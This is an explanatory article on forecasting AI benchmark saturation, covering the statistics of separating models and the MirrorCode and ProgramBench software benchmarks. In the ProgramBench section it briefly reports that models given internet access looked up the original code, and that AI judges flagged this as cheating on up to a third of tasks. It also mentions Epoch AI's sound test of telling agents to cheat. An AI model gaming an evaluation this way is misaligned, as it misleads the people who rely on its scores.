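# Forecasting when AI benchmarks will saturate, and why some benchmark authors will not give a date

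## What does it mean for a benchmark to saturate, and how long do benchmarks last?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The tasks might be exam questions in law or chemistry, or practical work such as repairing software or operating a computer. A benchmark *saturates* when its scores no longer separate the best models, usually because those scores are close to the maximum. Models have improved so quickly that many benchmarks now saturate within a few years of their release, and some within months. People who build, fund or rely on benchmarks would like to know the date in advance. Some benchmark authors have offered one, but others decline to, including Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, who developed a software benchmark called MirrorCode.

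Benchmark results can affect funding and interest across a whole field. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives two examples. In 1987, the best AI systems did no better than plain statistical methods on the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's first speech-to-text benchmark, and the poor results contributed to a long decline in funding. Interest returned in 2012, when a neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin on ImageNet, an image classification benchmark.

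### Floor and ceiling

A model's score is normally the percentage of tasks it gets right. Every benchmark has a floor, the score a model with no relevant ability would get, and a ceiling, the highest score a solver that makes no mistakes could reach. On a multiple-choice test with four options, the floor is 25%, because guessing gets a quarter of them right. On a test that requires a working program, the floor is about zero. The ceiling is often below 100%, since some tasks have faulty answer keys or checks.

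Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge from 2020, have risen from near chance to near the practical maximum. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that GPT-2 scored 32.4%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, followed by GPT-3 with 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 with 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 with 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so Lee puts the practical ceiling near 93%. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and AI companies have stopped reporting their MMLU scores.

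Scores reflect differences in ability only between these limits. Two models that guess at every question will both score about 25% on MMLU, even if one is much closer than the other to understanding the material. Near the top, models of different ability can also get similar scores, just as an accountant and a research mathematician would both get full marks on an arithmetic test for nine-year-olds.

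A benchmark can saturate even if its score is not a percentage. METR, a group in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, reports a *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. This measure has no upper limit in principle, but the hardest tasks in METR's early 2026 suite took people about 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of these, leaving few failures for estimating an upper bound. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee reports that METR's Joel Becker said adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours. As the suite saturated, the confidence interval widened while the estimate kept rising.

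### Two definitions that give different dates

A benchmark can be defined as saturated once any model reaches a fixed score, say 90%, or once the differences between the top models are too small to distinguish from chance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) uses both definitions. It marks scores above 90% as saturated. It also defines a benchmark's discriminability as the standard deviation of scores among models released at about the same time, and the benchmark is saturated when this spread shrinks towards zero.

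Anyone can check whether a score has passed a threshold, so thresholds suit bets and forecasting questions. But the same threshold can be far below one benchmark's ceiling and close to or above another's. Krakauer fitted growth curves to the best scores over time and estimated a ceiling of 94% for MMLU and 92% for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. If the GPQA Diamond estimate is right, a 90% threshold is only two points below the ceiling, and if the ceiling were slightly lower, no model could ever reach the threshold. These estimates are uncertain, because Krakauer had only seven or eight points per curve for those two benchmarks. For HumanEval, a coding test, the same method produced an impossible ceiling of 104%.

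Loss of separation depends on statistics, and above all on the number of tasks. If a model scores a proportion *s* on *n* tasks, the standard error of that score is roughly √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). On 500 tasks at 90% this comes to √(0.9 × 0.1/500), or about 1.3 percentage points. The error on the difference between two such models is larger, about 1.9 points, so one model has to lead by some 3.7 points before the usual 95% test rules out chance. A lead of 92% to 90% may therefore be noise. (Comparing the models task by task sharpens the test somewhat, because both face the same hard and easy tasks.)

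A benchmark can stop separating the top entries long before scores reach a fixed threshold, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs for a model to fix. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) grouped the entries on its public leaderboard into tiers that the benchmark cannot statistically separate any further. In September 2024 the top ten spanned 19.2 points and fell into three tiers. Since March 2025 they have formed one or two. By September 2026 they spanned 3.6 points, all between 76% and 80%, and formed a single tier, though they split into two in 59% of the paper's resamples of the tasks. None of the 45 pairs within the top ten differed significantly. The leaderboard had therefore begun to lose separation by the spring of 2025, but a year and a half later it had still not saturated by a 90% threshold.

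The ten entries together solved 91% of the tasks, so 80% was not the true ceiling. Most of the tasks that any one entry failed were solved by another. Dong and colleagues conclude that the benchmark stopped being able to rank entries before all its tasks had been solved.

Models can also pass 90% on a benchmark before it stops distinguishing between them. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the standard error of a 90% score is only a quarter of a point. GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%, 1.5 points above GPT-4o's 88.7% in 2024. That gap is about four times the sampling error on the difference, so MMLU could still separate the two models if sampling error is the only concern. But so small a gap may not mean anything, because some of the questions are faulty and changes in prompting can affect scores.

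Whether a benchmark has saturated also depends on how it is scored. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests, officially scored by how well an entry performs in each. On that score, Dong and colleagues found three tiers among the top ten models. When they rescored the same runs as pass or fail against the median human contestant, five models passed 39 of the 40 contests, and the top ten formed a single tier. A forecast of saturation therefore needs to specify a scoring rule as well as a criterion. Otherwise, two people can agree on every result and still disagree about whether the benchmark has saturated.

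### Measuring saturation across 60 benchmarks

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt so far to measure saturation by a single standard. It defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and approaching the ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below the ceiling, the paper calls this *stagnation*, which may end when a new kind of model arrives. Slides for the paper (Akhtar and Reuel, 2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example of stagnation that ended this way.

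To put a number on saturation, they take the best score on a benchmark, *s*₁, and the fifth best, *s*₅, and divide the gap by the standard error of the difference:

R = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

The index S is 1 when the top five scores are tied and falls towards 0 as they spread out. A gap of one standard error gives an S of 0.37, and a gap of two gives 0.02. The authors call a benchmark highly saturated when S is 0.7 or above, and very highly saturated from 0.9.

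The standard error in this formula is not the ordinary one. The benchmarks ranged from a few dozen tasks to several hundred thousand, and with ordinary errors the giant ones would have looked unsaturated almost whatever their scores. The authors therefore replaced the number of tasks, *n*, by its square root. For 500 tasks at 90% this gives an error of about 6.3 points where the ordinary formula gives 1.3. The choice has large effects, as their own worked examples show when one applies the formula to them again with the full number of tasks:

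| Benchmark | Tasks | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Index S as published | S with the ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

The order of the benchmarks hardly changes, and Akhtar and colleagues report the same for their full set, where the two versions of the index have a rank correlation of 0.92. But only 18.3% of the benchmarks keep the same label, out of five, when the formula uses the full number of tasks. The index is therefore a reasonable guide to which of two benchmarks is more saturated, but a poor guide to whether a given benchmark has saturated yet, which is what a forecaster needs to know to predict a date.

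The index also differs from the definition in how it treats the ceiling. True ceilings are rarely known, so the index uses the best observed score instead. The top model is therefore at the "ceiling" of every benchmark automatically, and the definition's second condition has no effect. LiveBench has the highest value in the table even though its top scores are only about 79%, which the paper itself describes as stagnation.

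Akhtar and colleagues collected benchmarks from 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and from highly cited benchmark papers. They kept the text-only benchmarks that had clear documentation and a usable leaderboard, which left 60. A team of 23 researchers annotated these for 14 properties, such as age, number of tasks, language, answer format and who wrote the questions. On the published index, 29 of the 60 were highly or very highly saturated, 14 of them very highly, which is the source of the claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated. Using the ordinary error, which is smaller, could lower this count but not raise it, because a smaller error always lowers the index.

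Older benchmarks were only somewhat more likely to be saturated. Among benchmarks less than 24 months old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but in a regression that considered the benchmarks' properties together, age and the number of tasks had the most consistent effects. Benchmarks with more tasks tended to be less saturated, partly because the index's formula includes the number of tasks. Using more tasks is still good advice, because it reduces error and so keeps models with close scores distinguishable for longer. Popularity, measured by citations and by appearances in developers' reports, had no significant link with saturation once age was taken into account.

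Encouragingly for benchmark design, the paper reports that expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of comparable age, and that several, including BIG-Bench Hard, had resisted saturation despite long exposure. It adds that crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, so age may explain part of the difference.

Akhtar and colleagues are less careful about private test sets. Benchmark builders often keep their questions secret to stop the answers from leaking into models' training data, a problem known as contamination. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks and concluded that secrecy alone does not prevent saturation; the slides list private test sets among the myths that the study dispelled. But they compared 56 public benchmarks with only 4 private ones. If two of the four had been saturated, a 95% confidence interval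 for the true share would have run from about 7% to 93%. With so few private benchmarks, the study would probably not have detected an effect even if secrecy doubled a benchmark's life.

### How long benchmarks have lasted

Estimates of how long benchmarks typically last are rough and differ somewhat. The host of a 2026 Epoch AI podcast says most last months and the really good ones last a year or two. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* warns that evaluations meant to stay hard for years now saturate in months, but also says that harder tests stay useful for "only a few years". The lifespans of individual benchmarks span about the same range.

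MMLU lasted around four years, from 2020 to 2024. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of 89 command-line tasks described in a 2026 paper. By November 2026 its top ten formed a single tier, according to Dong and colleagues. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions from early 2025, still separated models a year later. Its best score rose from 13.4% at release to 44.7% in April 2026, according to Lee.

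GPQA is the benchmark people cite most often as long-lived. It came out in November 2023, when the best model tested, GPT-4, scored 38.8%. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, argued on the podcast that GPQA was "only really saturated in winter of 2025, two years later". The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in between. Burnham recalls that some mathematics benchmarks were completely saturated when the earliest of these models, OpenAI's o1, came out. GPQA scores also jumped, but they still had room to rise. He credits the effort that went into the questions. Several experts reviewed each one, and specialists tried questions from one another's fields, which showed that a chemistry question was hard even for a physicist.

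Burnham names no criterion, so his figure of two years is a judgement. It fits the other evidence fairly well. In the leaderboard data that Akhtar and colleagues collected, the top five models on GPQA Diamond scored between 82.9% and 87.7%. Those scores give a saturation index of 0.80 with the 564 questions listed in their table, or 0.88 with the 198 in the standard Diamond set. Both values are high but still short of a 90% threshold. By May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called GPQA "clearly saturated". The explanation is harder to check than the date. It agrees with the finding on expert curation, but GPQA is only one benchmark, and people chose it as an example because it had lasted.

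A benchmark can also be saturated on the day it is released. Burnham finds such a benchmark disappointing but still worth having, because it turns a vague impression of progress into a measurement.

### What past lifespans can tell a forecaster

A forecast of when a new benchmark will saturate can start from the base rate, which is how long similar benchmarks lasted. The cases above suggest a starting guess of a few months to two years for a test aimed at today's best models, with a smaller chance that it lasts longer. This guess is useful mainly as a check on optimism. An author who expects a conventional question-and-answer benchmark to last five years should have a reason to think it will outlast most recent ones.

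The base rate is less reliable than it looks, however, partly because of which benchmarks get counted. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected 3,765 benchmarks across 947 AI tasks and found that only 51% had results from three or more points in time. The rest have too few results over time to estimate a lifespan. Among those with longer records, a cluster of 378 came close to their ceilings very early and then barely moved. Akhtar and colleagues looked mostly at benchmarks that developers were still reporting, which leaves out tests that saturated fast and disappeared, and tests so hard that nobody bothered with them. It is unclear which omission matters more.

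Their figures also describe a single moment, so they don't show how long each benchmark took to saturate. A six-year-old benchmark that counts as saturated may have reached that state after ten months or after five years, and the percentage would be the same. Estimating lifespans would require a start date and an end date for each benchmark, and some allowance for those that have not saturated yet. Old benchmarks that look unsaturated may not be, because many leaderboards omit the newest models, and a wide spread among five outdated entries is weak evidence about the current frontier.

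Benchmarks tend to saturate in groups. Burnham points to three jumps in ability that each led a group of benchmarks to saturate within a short time: one around GPT-4, one with the reasoning models, and one when coding agents began to work reliably. Twenty mathematics tests that saturated because of the same new training method are closer to one observation than to twenty, so a forecaster who treats them as independent will be far too confident. The main uncertainty is when the next jump will come, and the lifespan data does not capture it.

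Finally, a new benchmark may not resemble the old ones. Its authors choose how hard to make it, and how long it lasts depends partly on whether the best model starts at 5% or 60%. Epoch AI's newsletter argues that it is obsolete to build benchmarks from text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do in several hours. It recommends giving up at least one of those features, for instance by posing mathematics problems that no human has solved. Such benchmarks have few predecessors and hardly any base rate, so forecasts depend more on early scores and on broader measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale.

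### Who wants a date

Benchmark builders need a saturation forecast to decide how difficult to make the tasks, and whether a test that takes six months to build will still be hard when it is finished. Funders, who may pay millions of dollars for a benchmark, want to know how many months of useful measurement they will get. Laboratories have to choose which tests to run and report with each new model, and replacing tests frequently makes their own progress hard to follow. Dong and colleagues found that, across 57 reports on flagship models, only a third of the results on agent benchmarks were comparable with those for the same company's previous flagship. Regulators use benchmarks to help decide matters such as which models count as a systemic risk under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act. They often cannot revise a fixed list of tests as fast as the tests stop being useful, so they need to know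 when to start looking for replacements.

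## What do benchmark authors say when asked for a saturation date?

Benchmark authors give different answers, even when their benchmarks are alike. MirrorCode and ProgramBench both ask a model to rebuild an existing command-line program from its documentation and a copy that the model can run but not read. In interviews published or held in May 2026, Tom Adamczewski, who developed MirrorCode, would not predict when models would saturate it, while John Yang, who developed ProgramBench, thought a model might score 80% on his benchmark in a year or a year and a half.

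### Adamczewski's answer

Adamczewski spoke on Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast episode released on 1 May 2026. After he explained that models could complete many of the tasks he had meant to be hard, the host asked whether there was still plenty of room to make the benchmark harder, with tasks that would take a person a month or a year. Nobody asked him outright for a date, but he raised the subject himself and admitted that he might be "a little bit dodging" the episode's main question.

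According to Epoch AI's transcript, he did not want to make strong predictions about whether AI would manage such tasks. He wanted MirrorCode to show what AI can do on precisely specified software tasks across several orders of magnitude of difficulty, and cared "a bit less" about whether it would saturate by a certain date. He agreed that the date was relevant, because people want to keep tracking AI progress, but did not feel confident predicting it.

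Adamczewski then said he was "torn between two inclinations". On one hand, it would seem crazy for AI to rebuild the largest software projects ever made, which took hundreds of people many years. On the other, models had already rebuilt a 16,000-line program in MirrorCode and made substantial progress on its hardest task. Separately, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had used AI to write a working C compiler, which turns C code into a program a computer can run. Adamczewski said he ended up "just being very uncertain".

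Part of the difficulty was that some of his evidence came from a compiler project that Carlini had chosen to stop. His impression was that Carlini did so largely on gut feeling, when the AI's attempts at optimisation had begun to introduce bugs, or Carlini may not have wanted to spend more than $20,000. The result shows what the AI had achieved by then, but not how much further it could have gone.

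Adamczewski had also underestimated progress before. He had planned MirrorCode as a really hard benchmark, but models saturated many of its early tasks while he was still building it. He concluded that even an author who tries to allow for future progress "might still be underestimating it".

Adamczewski did make one forecast, which has no date because it concerns models that already existed. The hardest tasks at the time were programs of roughly 100,000 lines, which the best systems could not complete with up to about a billion tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write). His best guess was that these systems could complete everything up to that size with more tokens, though he was very uncertain about this too. If it was right, the time to saturation depended less on future models than on how much someone would spend on a run and how large a program Epoch AI would add.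 The team had also not yet decided which tasks to release, which would have made any date hard to interpret, though Adamczewski did not give this as a reason.

His colleague Greg Burnham did give a timeframe on the episode. He estimated that it would be "six months to three years", leaning towards the later end, before someone could ask an AI for a benchmark in a given field and get one built from scratch.

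### Yang's forecast for ProgramBench

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 open-source programs, ranging from small utilities to the database SQLite and FFmpeg, which converts audio and video. The median program has 8,635 lines of code, and the largest has 2.7 million. An AI agent explored each original program and wrote tests of its behaviour, producing 248,853 tests in total and a median of 770 per program. Models never see these tests. They can write in any programming language, but they have no internet access and must finish within six hours and 1,000 steps. All use the same deliberately simple scaffold, mini-SWE-agent.

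A model gets credit for a program only if its version passes every test. The team also reports how often a model passes at least 95% of a program's tests, but this is a much weaker result, since it allows 38 failures on a program with 770 tests. In the paper, all nine models scored 0% on the main measure. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on six of the 200 programs.

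Yang gave his forecast about a week after the launch, in Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026), an interview that the company published on 3 June. By then a model had rebuilt its first program. The interviewer, Snorkel AI co-founder Vincent Sunn Chen, asked when the first model would reach 80%, in a round of quick questions where he welcomed "hot takes". Yang joked that he hoped it would not be too soon, then answered, according to the fuller transcript, "maybe like a year, maybe like a year and a half from now". He called one year his more bullish estimate and said he was happy to be proven wrong. Counted from mid-May 2026, his range runs from May to November 2027, so the forecast is still open.

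His main reason was that the programs vary widely in difficulty. The first one a model rebuilt was cmatrix, which fills a terminal with falling green characters. The team's difficulty rating, based on lines of code and the number of other software packages a program needs, puts cmatrix among the easiest and SQLite, FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter among the hardest. Yang equated 80% with 160 complete programs, and thought these might include focused tools such as ripgrep, which searches text. He suspected that the remaining 40 would form a long tail, though he said they might not take long either.

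The test results support his view of the difficulty. Yang and colleagues found that the order of difficulty was broadly the same for different models, with small utilities among the easiest programs and FFmpeg and PHP among the hardest. Models will therefore probably solve the easier programs first. But this doesn't explain why reaching 80% should take a year rather than six months or three years. Yang gave no rate of progress, and with only one program solved, there was hardly any trend to extend. He said that the type of task in SWE-bench, his earlier benchmark of software bugs, had been meaningful for two years. His forecast for ProgramBench is somewhat shorter, and within the usual lifespan of a demanding benchmark.

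The rule that a program must pass every test makes the timing harder to guess, because scores could stay low for a long time while models improve, and then jump. Suppose a model has the same chance of passing each of 770 tests, and the tests are independent. At 99.5% per test, its chance of passing all of them is 0.995⁷⁷⁰, or about 2%. At 99.9%, it is 46%. Real tests are not independent, since one bug can cause many failures, so the jump would probably be smaller.

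### ProgramBench scores since launch

The ProgramBench (2026) website showed the first success on 11 May. In a post about it, Yang's co-author Kilian Lieret (2026) noted that GPT 5.5 had solved the task at both the high and extra-high reasoning settings, and had chosen a different programming language each time. Vals AI, an independent evaluator, reports a later result on its test results page, *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

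| Results as of | Model and reasoning effort | Programs that pass every test | Programs that pass at least 95% of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, default | 0% | 3.0% |
| 11 May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, extra-high | 0% | 4.5% |
| 11 May 2026 | GPT 5.5, default | 0% | 1.5% |
| 11 May 2026 | GPT 5.5, high | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| 11 May 2026 | GPT 5.5, extra-high | 0.5% | 13.5% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, maximum | 7.0% (probable) | – |

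The September score of 7.0% is probably for ProgramBench, but it appears without a label. Vals AI reports a standard error of 1.81 points, which matches 14 successes in ProgramBench's 200 tasks. Fable 5.1 ranked third of 66 models on that test, so the frontier score was probably somewhat higher.

In May, GPT 5.5 passed 95% of the tests on three programs at its default reasoning effort and on 27 programs at extra-high. The frontier score can therefore rise without a new model if someone runs an existing one for longer. MirrorCode also suggests that the score can rise. A model there rebuilt a 16,000-line program, nearly twice the size of ProgramBench's median program, although models in MirrorCode could use far more tokens.

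The increase from 0% to 7% in four months doesn't yet show whether Yang's forecast is much too early or about right. If models kept adding programs at the average rate from May to September, about three and a half a month, they would complete around 65 by November 2027, far short of 160. But benchmark scores often rise faster after a slow start, and the all-tests rule makes this more likely here.

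Yang's forecast of 80%, by which he meant 160 complete programs, has not come true. AnotherWrapper's *ProgramBench* (2026), a web page that ranks models, listed Fable 5.1 at 87.6% on 1 September, but it does not define that score, which is probably the average share of tests passed. On their website, the ProgramBench team reject that average as a main measure and call it "extremely misleading", because every program includes very easy tests, such as whether it prints its help text.

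Anthropic's safeguards sometimes redirect requests from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. According to a chart in the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the rate of these fallbacks on ProgramBench is 100%. A ProgramBench score listed under Fable 5's name may therefore partly or wholly measure Opus 4.8.

Whether models can reach 80% also depends on how many of the tasks are possible. The team say they all are, because the original programs pass all the tests and a model can discover any behaviour by running the original. The first point is weak evidence, because a program can pass a test of its own behaviour even if an outsider could never work that behaviour out. Yang and colleagues checked for this problem by auditing all 200 tasks, and found no tests that used undocumented commands. In five programs, the output might depend on details of the original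 code, but none of the tests for those programs checked such output.

A forum commenter, kimjune01, disagrees, claiming that a model could not reasonably work out about 25 of the programs from the copy it can run. The comment doesn't list them, so the claim is hard to assess. If it were correct, the highest possible score would be 87.5%, and a model would need to rebuild 160 of the 175 possible programs, or 91%, to score 80%. The company Vetto has made a 50-task remake, *ProgramBench Vetted*, which is meant to fix problems with fairness and test quality. If people switch to such a version, the original may never get enough attention to settle Yang's forecast.

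The team may also change the benchmark. They say they can add tests if a faulty program passes the existing ones, which could lower existing scores, and they might change the rules if models begin to reproduce the original code from memory. They plan to accept results from other scaffolds, including teams of agents, which could raise scores. Chen did not specify in the question whether such results would count. The team are less likely to allow internet access. When they tried it, AI judges flagged cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks for the three strongest of the four models tested, usually because a model had looked up the original code.

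### Forecasts from other benchmark authors

In January 2025, Long Phan and colleagues, who created Humanity's Last Exam, wrote that models could plausibly exceed 50% on it by the end of that year. They gave a clear threshold and deadline but no probability, so they would not be proved wrong if models fell short.

Whether models met the forecast depends on which tools and questions are allowed. By Lee's figures, models had still not reached 50% in April 2026. But in July 2025 xAI reported 50.7% on the questions without images for Grok 4 Heavy, a system that runs several agents in parallel and could search the web and run code. The same system scored 44.4% on the full exam. A reader who accepts tools and a text-only version could say that models met the forecast five months early, while someone who requires the full exam could say that they missed it.

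ForecastBench asks models to give probabilities for future events and compares their accuracy with that of people, including *superforecasters*, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which created the benchmark, extended the trend in model scores and projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Matching superforecasters would not mean the benchmark was saturated, because models could still surpass them and differ from one another. The interval extends more than a year past November 2026, so a miss that month would not refute the projection.

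Ofir Press, who co-created SWE-bench and ProgramBench, says that all benchmarks eventually become saturated, but he has not been definite about when. He wrote this in April 2026 in a comment on kmdupree's Hacker News post *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. He considered SWE-bench Verified saturated at 93.9%, a score he credited to Anthropic. Five months later, the best entries on its public leaderboard were still no higher than 80%, so even in retrospect the saturation date depends on which results are counted.

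These examples show several ways of answering, but not whether most authors would give a date. Yang named a range of months, the ForecastBench team calculated an interval, and Humanity's Last Exam called a date plausible without saying how likely it was.

### Why an author might not give a date

Adamczewski gave one reason, which was that he was very uncertain. This seems reasonable, given how little anyone knew about the effect of a larger inference budget. The jumps in ability that Burnham described make dates even harder to predict. He thinks one comes about every 18 months, but "you never know when the next spike is going to come".

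Uncertainty alone does not prevent a forecast. ForecastBench expressed its uncertainty as an interval of just over two years, and Adamczewski could have given a wide range too. When Burnham asked him how much AI had sped up his own work, Adamczewski said he was very uncertain about that as well, but would say a factor of two if forced to pick a number. Nobody pressed him in the same way about saturation.

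He also said that a date matters less to him than a description of what AI can do. This explains why he gave no date better than his uncertainty alone, since he has little reason to offer a number that he is unsure of and not very interested in. He still accepted that the date matters to people who track progress.

He probably declined to give a date partly because progress had surprised him. He said that he had underestimated it and that the early results had changed his mind about what AI can do, but he did not give this as his reason, so the link is partly an inference. Yang had seen people make a similar mistake, but he gave a date. When SWE-bench came out, some colleagues told him that it seemed impossible for models, and he heard the same about ProgramBench. He found the scepticism helpful but had faith that models would get there.

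The questions may explain part of the difference. Chen asked Yang about a particular score on a fixed set of 200 programs, and had told him a quick answer would do. Adamczewski's host asked a general question about a benchmark the team had not finished. This too is an inference, but an author who seems unwilling to forecast might answer if someone named a score, a budget and a set of tasks.

Authors might also avoid giving a date to protect their reputation or funding. A benchmark is less attractive to funders and users if its creator expects it to saturate within months, but a creator who predicts a long life risks embarrassment if it saturates early. Adamczewski remarked that if every other benchmark were saturated, "the premium on being the one team in the world" with an unsaturated one would be huge. Yang's joke about hoping 80% would not come too soon suggests the same interest. Neither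 cited reputation or money as a reason to avoid giving a date, and Yang gave one.

Adamczewski's openness is evidence against this motive. Before the benchmark's release, Adamczewski volunteered that models had saturated many of its early tasks and could probably do the hardest ones with a larger budget. An author protecting a benchmark's reputation would be unlikely to disclose this, since it could put off a funder more than a vague date would.

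Some authors try to avoid the problem through design. Adamczewski wanted a type of task whose difficulty he could keep increasing, up to the largest programs ever written. Yang still likes CodeClash, an earlier benchmark of his in which programs written by different models compete against each other, because a model can always score higher by writing a program that beats the current best. Such a benchmark has no maximum score to forecast, but like METR's time horizon, it could still saturate.

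## Why are software benchmarks especially hard to date?

Adamczewski and Yang found it hard to give a date partly because of how software benchmarks work. Most run a model's code against a set of tests and count a task as solved only if every test passes. Many also let the model work for hours or days. Small changes to the tests, the budget or the choice of tasks can move a score by tens of points. It is unclear when models will finish the few enormous tasks in MirrorCode. SWE-bench Verified has many faulty tasks, and for a long time it was unclear whether models could pass them at all.

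### How MirrorCode works

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* page describes 25 target programs, ranging from Unix utilities and compression tools to bioinformatics software and programming language interpreters. The model gets the documentation, some example tests, and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. It has no internet access, so it cannot translate existing code piece by piece and must work out a structure for the whole program.

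Each target has hundreds to thousands of tests, and the new version must produce exactly the same output as the original on all of them. The model can check its work against the visible tests any number of times. With access to every test, it could store the right answers in a table, so Epoch AI hides 34% of the tests on average. Scoring happens in a separate environment that doesn't contain the original program, so the model's code can't call the original. When Epoch AI told agents to cheat, none succeeded against the current setup.

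Models may still have an unfair advantage, because the targets are open-source programs whose code was probably in their training data. Epoch AI screened for memorised code, and models rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on some that did. Memorisation therefore probably doesn't explain most of the results, though Epoch AI does not rule out that it helped.

### One failed test out of 2,001

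Gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees, has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 nearly succeeded in 14 hours, at a cost of $251. The best attempts passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only an edge case in a rarely used command for changing date annotations. Epoch AI calls this near-perfect and describes gotree as reimplemented, but under the benchmark's rule the one failed test leaves it unsolved, the same result a program that doesn't run would get.

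Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466*, citing the MirrorCode paper, that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run and four more had a run that scored over 99%. The best runs therefore solve 68% of the programs if every test must pass, and 84% if 99% is enough. A new model that only fixed the last few edge cases in those four programs would raise the stricter score by 16 points, although its code would hardly differ from what models could already write.

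As on ProgramBench, steady progress can look like no progress followed by a burst. Suppose a model's programs contain *m* bugs on average, and the bugs occur independently. The chance that a program has none is then e^(−*m*). If new models halve the average every six months, from 8 to 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, the share of perfect programs rises from almost zero to 2%, 14%, 37% and 61%. A forecaster who saw only the first two scores would have little reason to expect the next three. The halving time is invented, and scores on a real benchmark would rise more gradually because its programs differ in difficulty. The share of tests passed would give an earlier warning, but easy tests inflate it.

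The choice of scoring rule can change how close a benchmark is to saturation, and even which model leads. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* tracks how code holds up as models keep adding to it. GPT 5.6 Sol passes 14% of the benchmark's 196 checkpoints under the strict rule and 71% under the most lenient one. GPT 6 Astra is slightly ahead of Sol under the strict rule, at 16%, but slightly behind under the lenient one, at 69%.

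Requiring every test to pass also makes a benchmark very sensitive to bad tests. If one test in 10,000 depended on something a model couldn't discover, a program with 2,000 tests would have about an 18% chance of containing at least one such test, which would make it impossible to solve fairly. Epoch AI says that its tasks provide enough information. The perfect runs confirm this for 17 of the programs, but not yet for the other eight.

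### What a larger budget can do

Many software benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 per task, according to Epoch AI, even when a person would need weeks for the same work. MirrorCode allows far more. A single attempt at one of its largest tasks ran for 19 days and cost $2,600.

The token budget can determine when a program first counts as solved. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) announced preliminary results that Epoch AI and METR published in April 2026. A summary of Epoch AI's post, in the newsletter *Links for 2026-04-12* (2026), said that models were still making progress on the harder tasks when they ran out of tokens. The hardest task in the post was to rebuild Pkl, Apple's 61,000-line configuration language, which Epoch AI thought Claude Opus 4.6 could plausibly do with a higher budget.

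The full paper, released soon afterwards in June, reports that Opus 4.7 rebuilt Pkl. But the researchers had both changed the model and lifted the billion-token limit for their largest targets, so it is hard to say which change mattered more. If Epoch AI was right in April, models could rebuild Pkl before anyone had paid for a run long enough to show it.

Epoch AI has since set up a leaderboard that uses different rules from the paper:

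| | Paper | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Target programs | All 25 | The 15 in the Medium and Large groups |
| Languages the model must write in | Six for Small and Medium programs | Two, generally Go and Ada |
| Tokens per attempt | 1 billion, except for Large programs | 10 billion |
| Time limit | None | 7 days |

According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks in the paper's configuration, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 32%. Epoch AI puts the leading models of a year earlier at about 30%, and says they managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. The top score thus rose by about 26 percentage points in a year. These figures date from June 2026, and companies have since released stronger models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Leaderboard scores for those models can't be used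 to extend the trend, because Epoch AI warns that they are not directly comparable with the paper's scores.

The choice of programs alone can roughly halve a model's score. Suppose that a model solves all ten Small programs and four of the other 15, and that every program counts equally. It scores 14 out of 25, or 56%, on the full set, but only 4 out of 15, or 27%, on the leaderboard's set. If both scores were plotted on one line, the model would appear to have suddenly become less capable. The larger token budget raises scores and could make an old model look like a new one. The seven-day limit can lower them, since it would have stopped the 19-day run less than halfway through.

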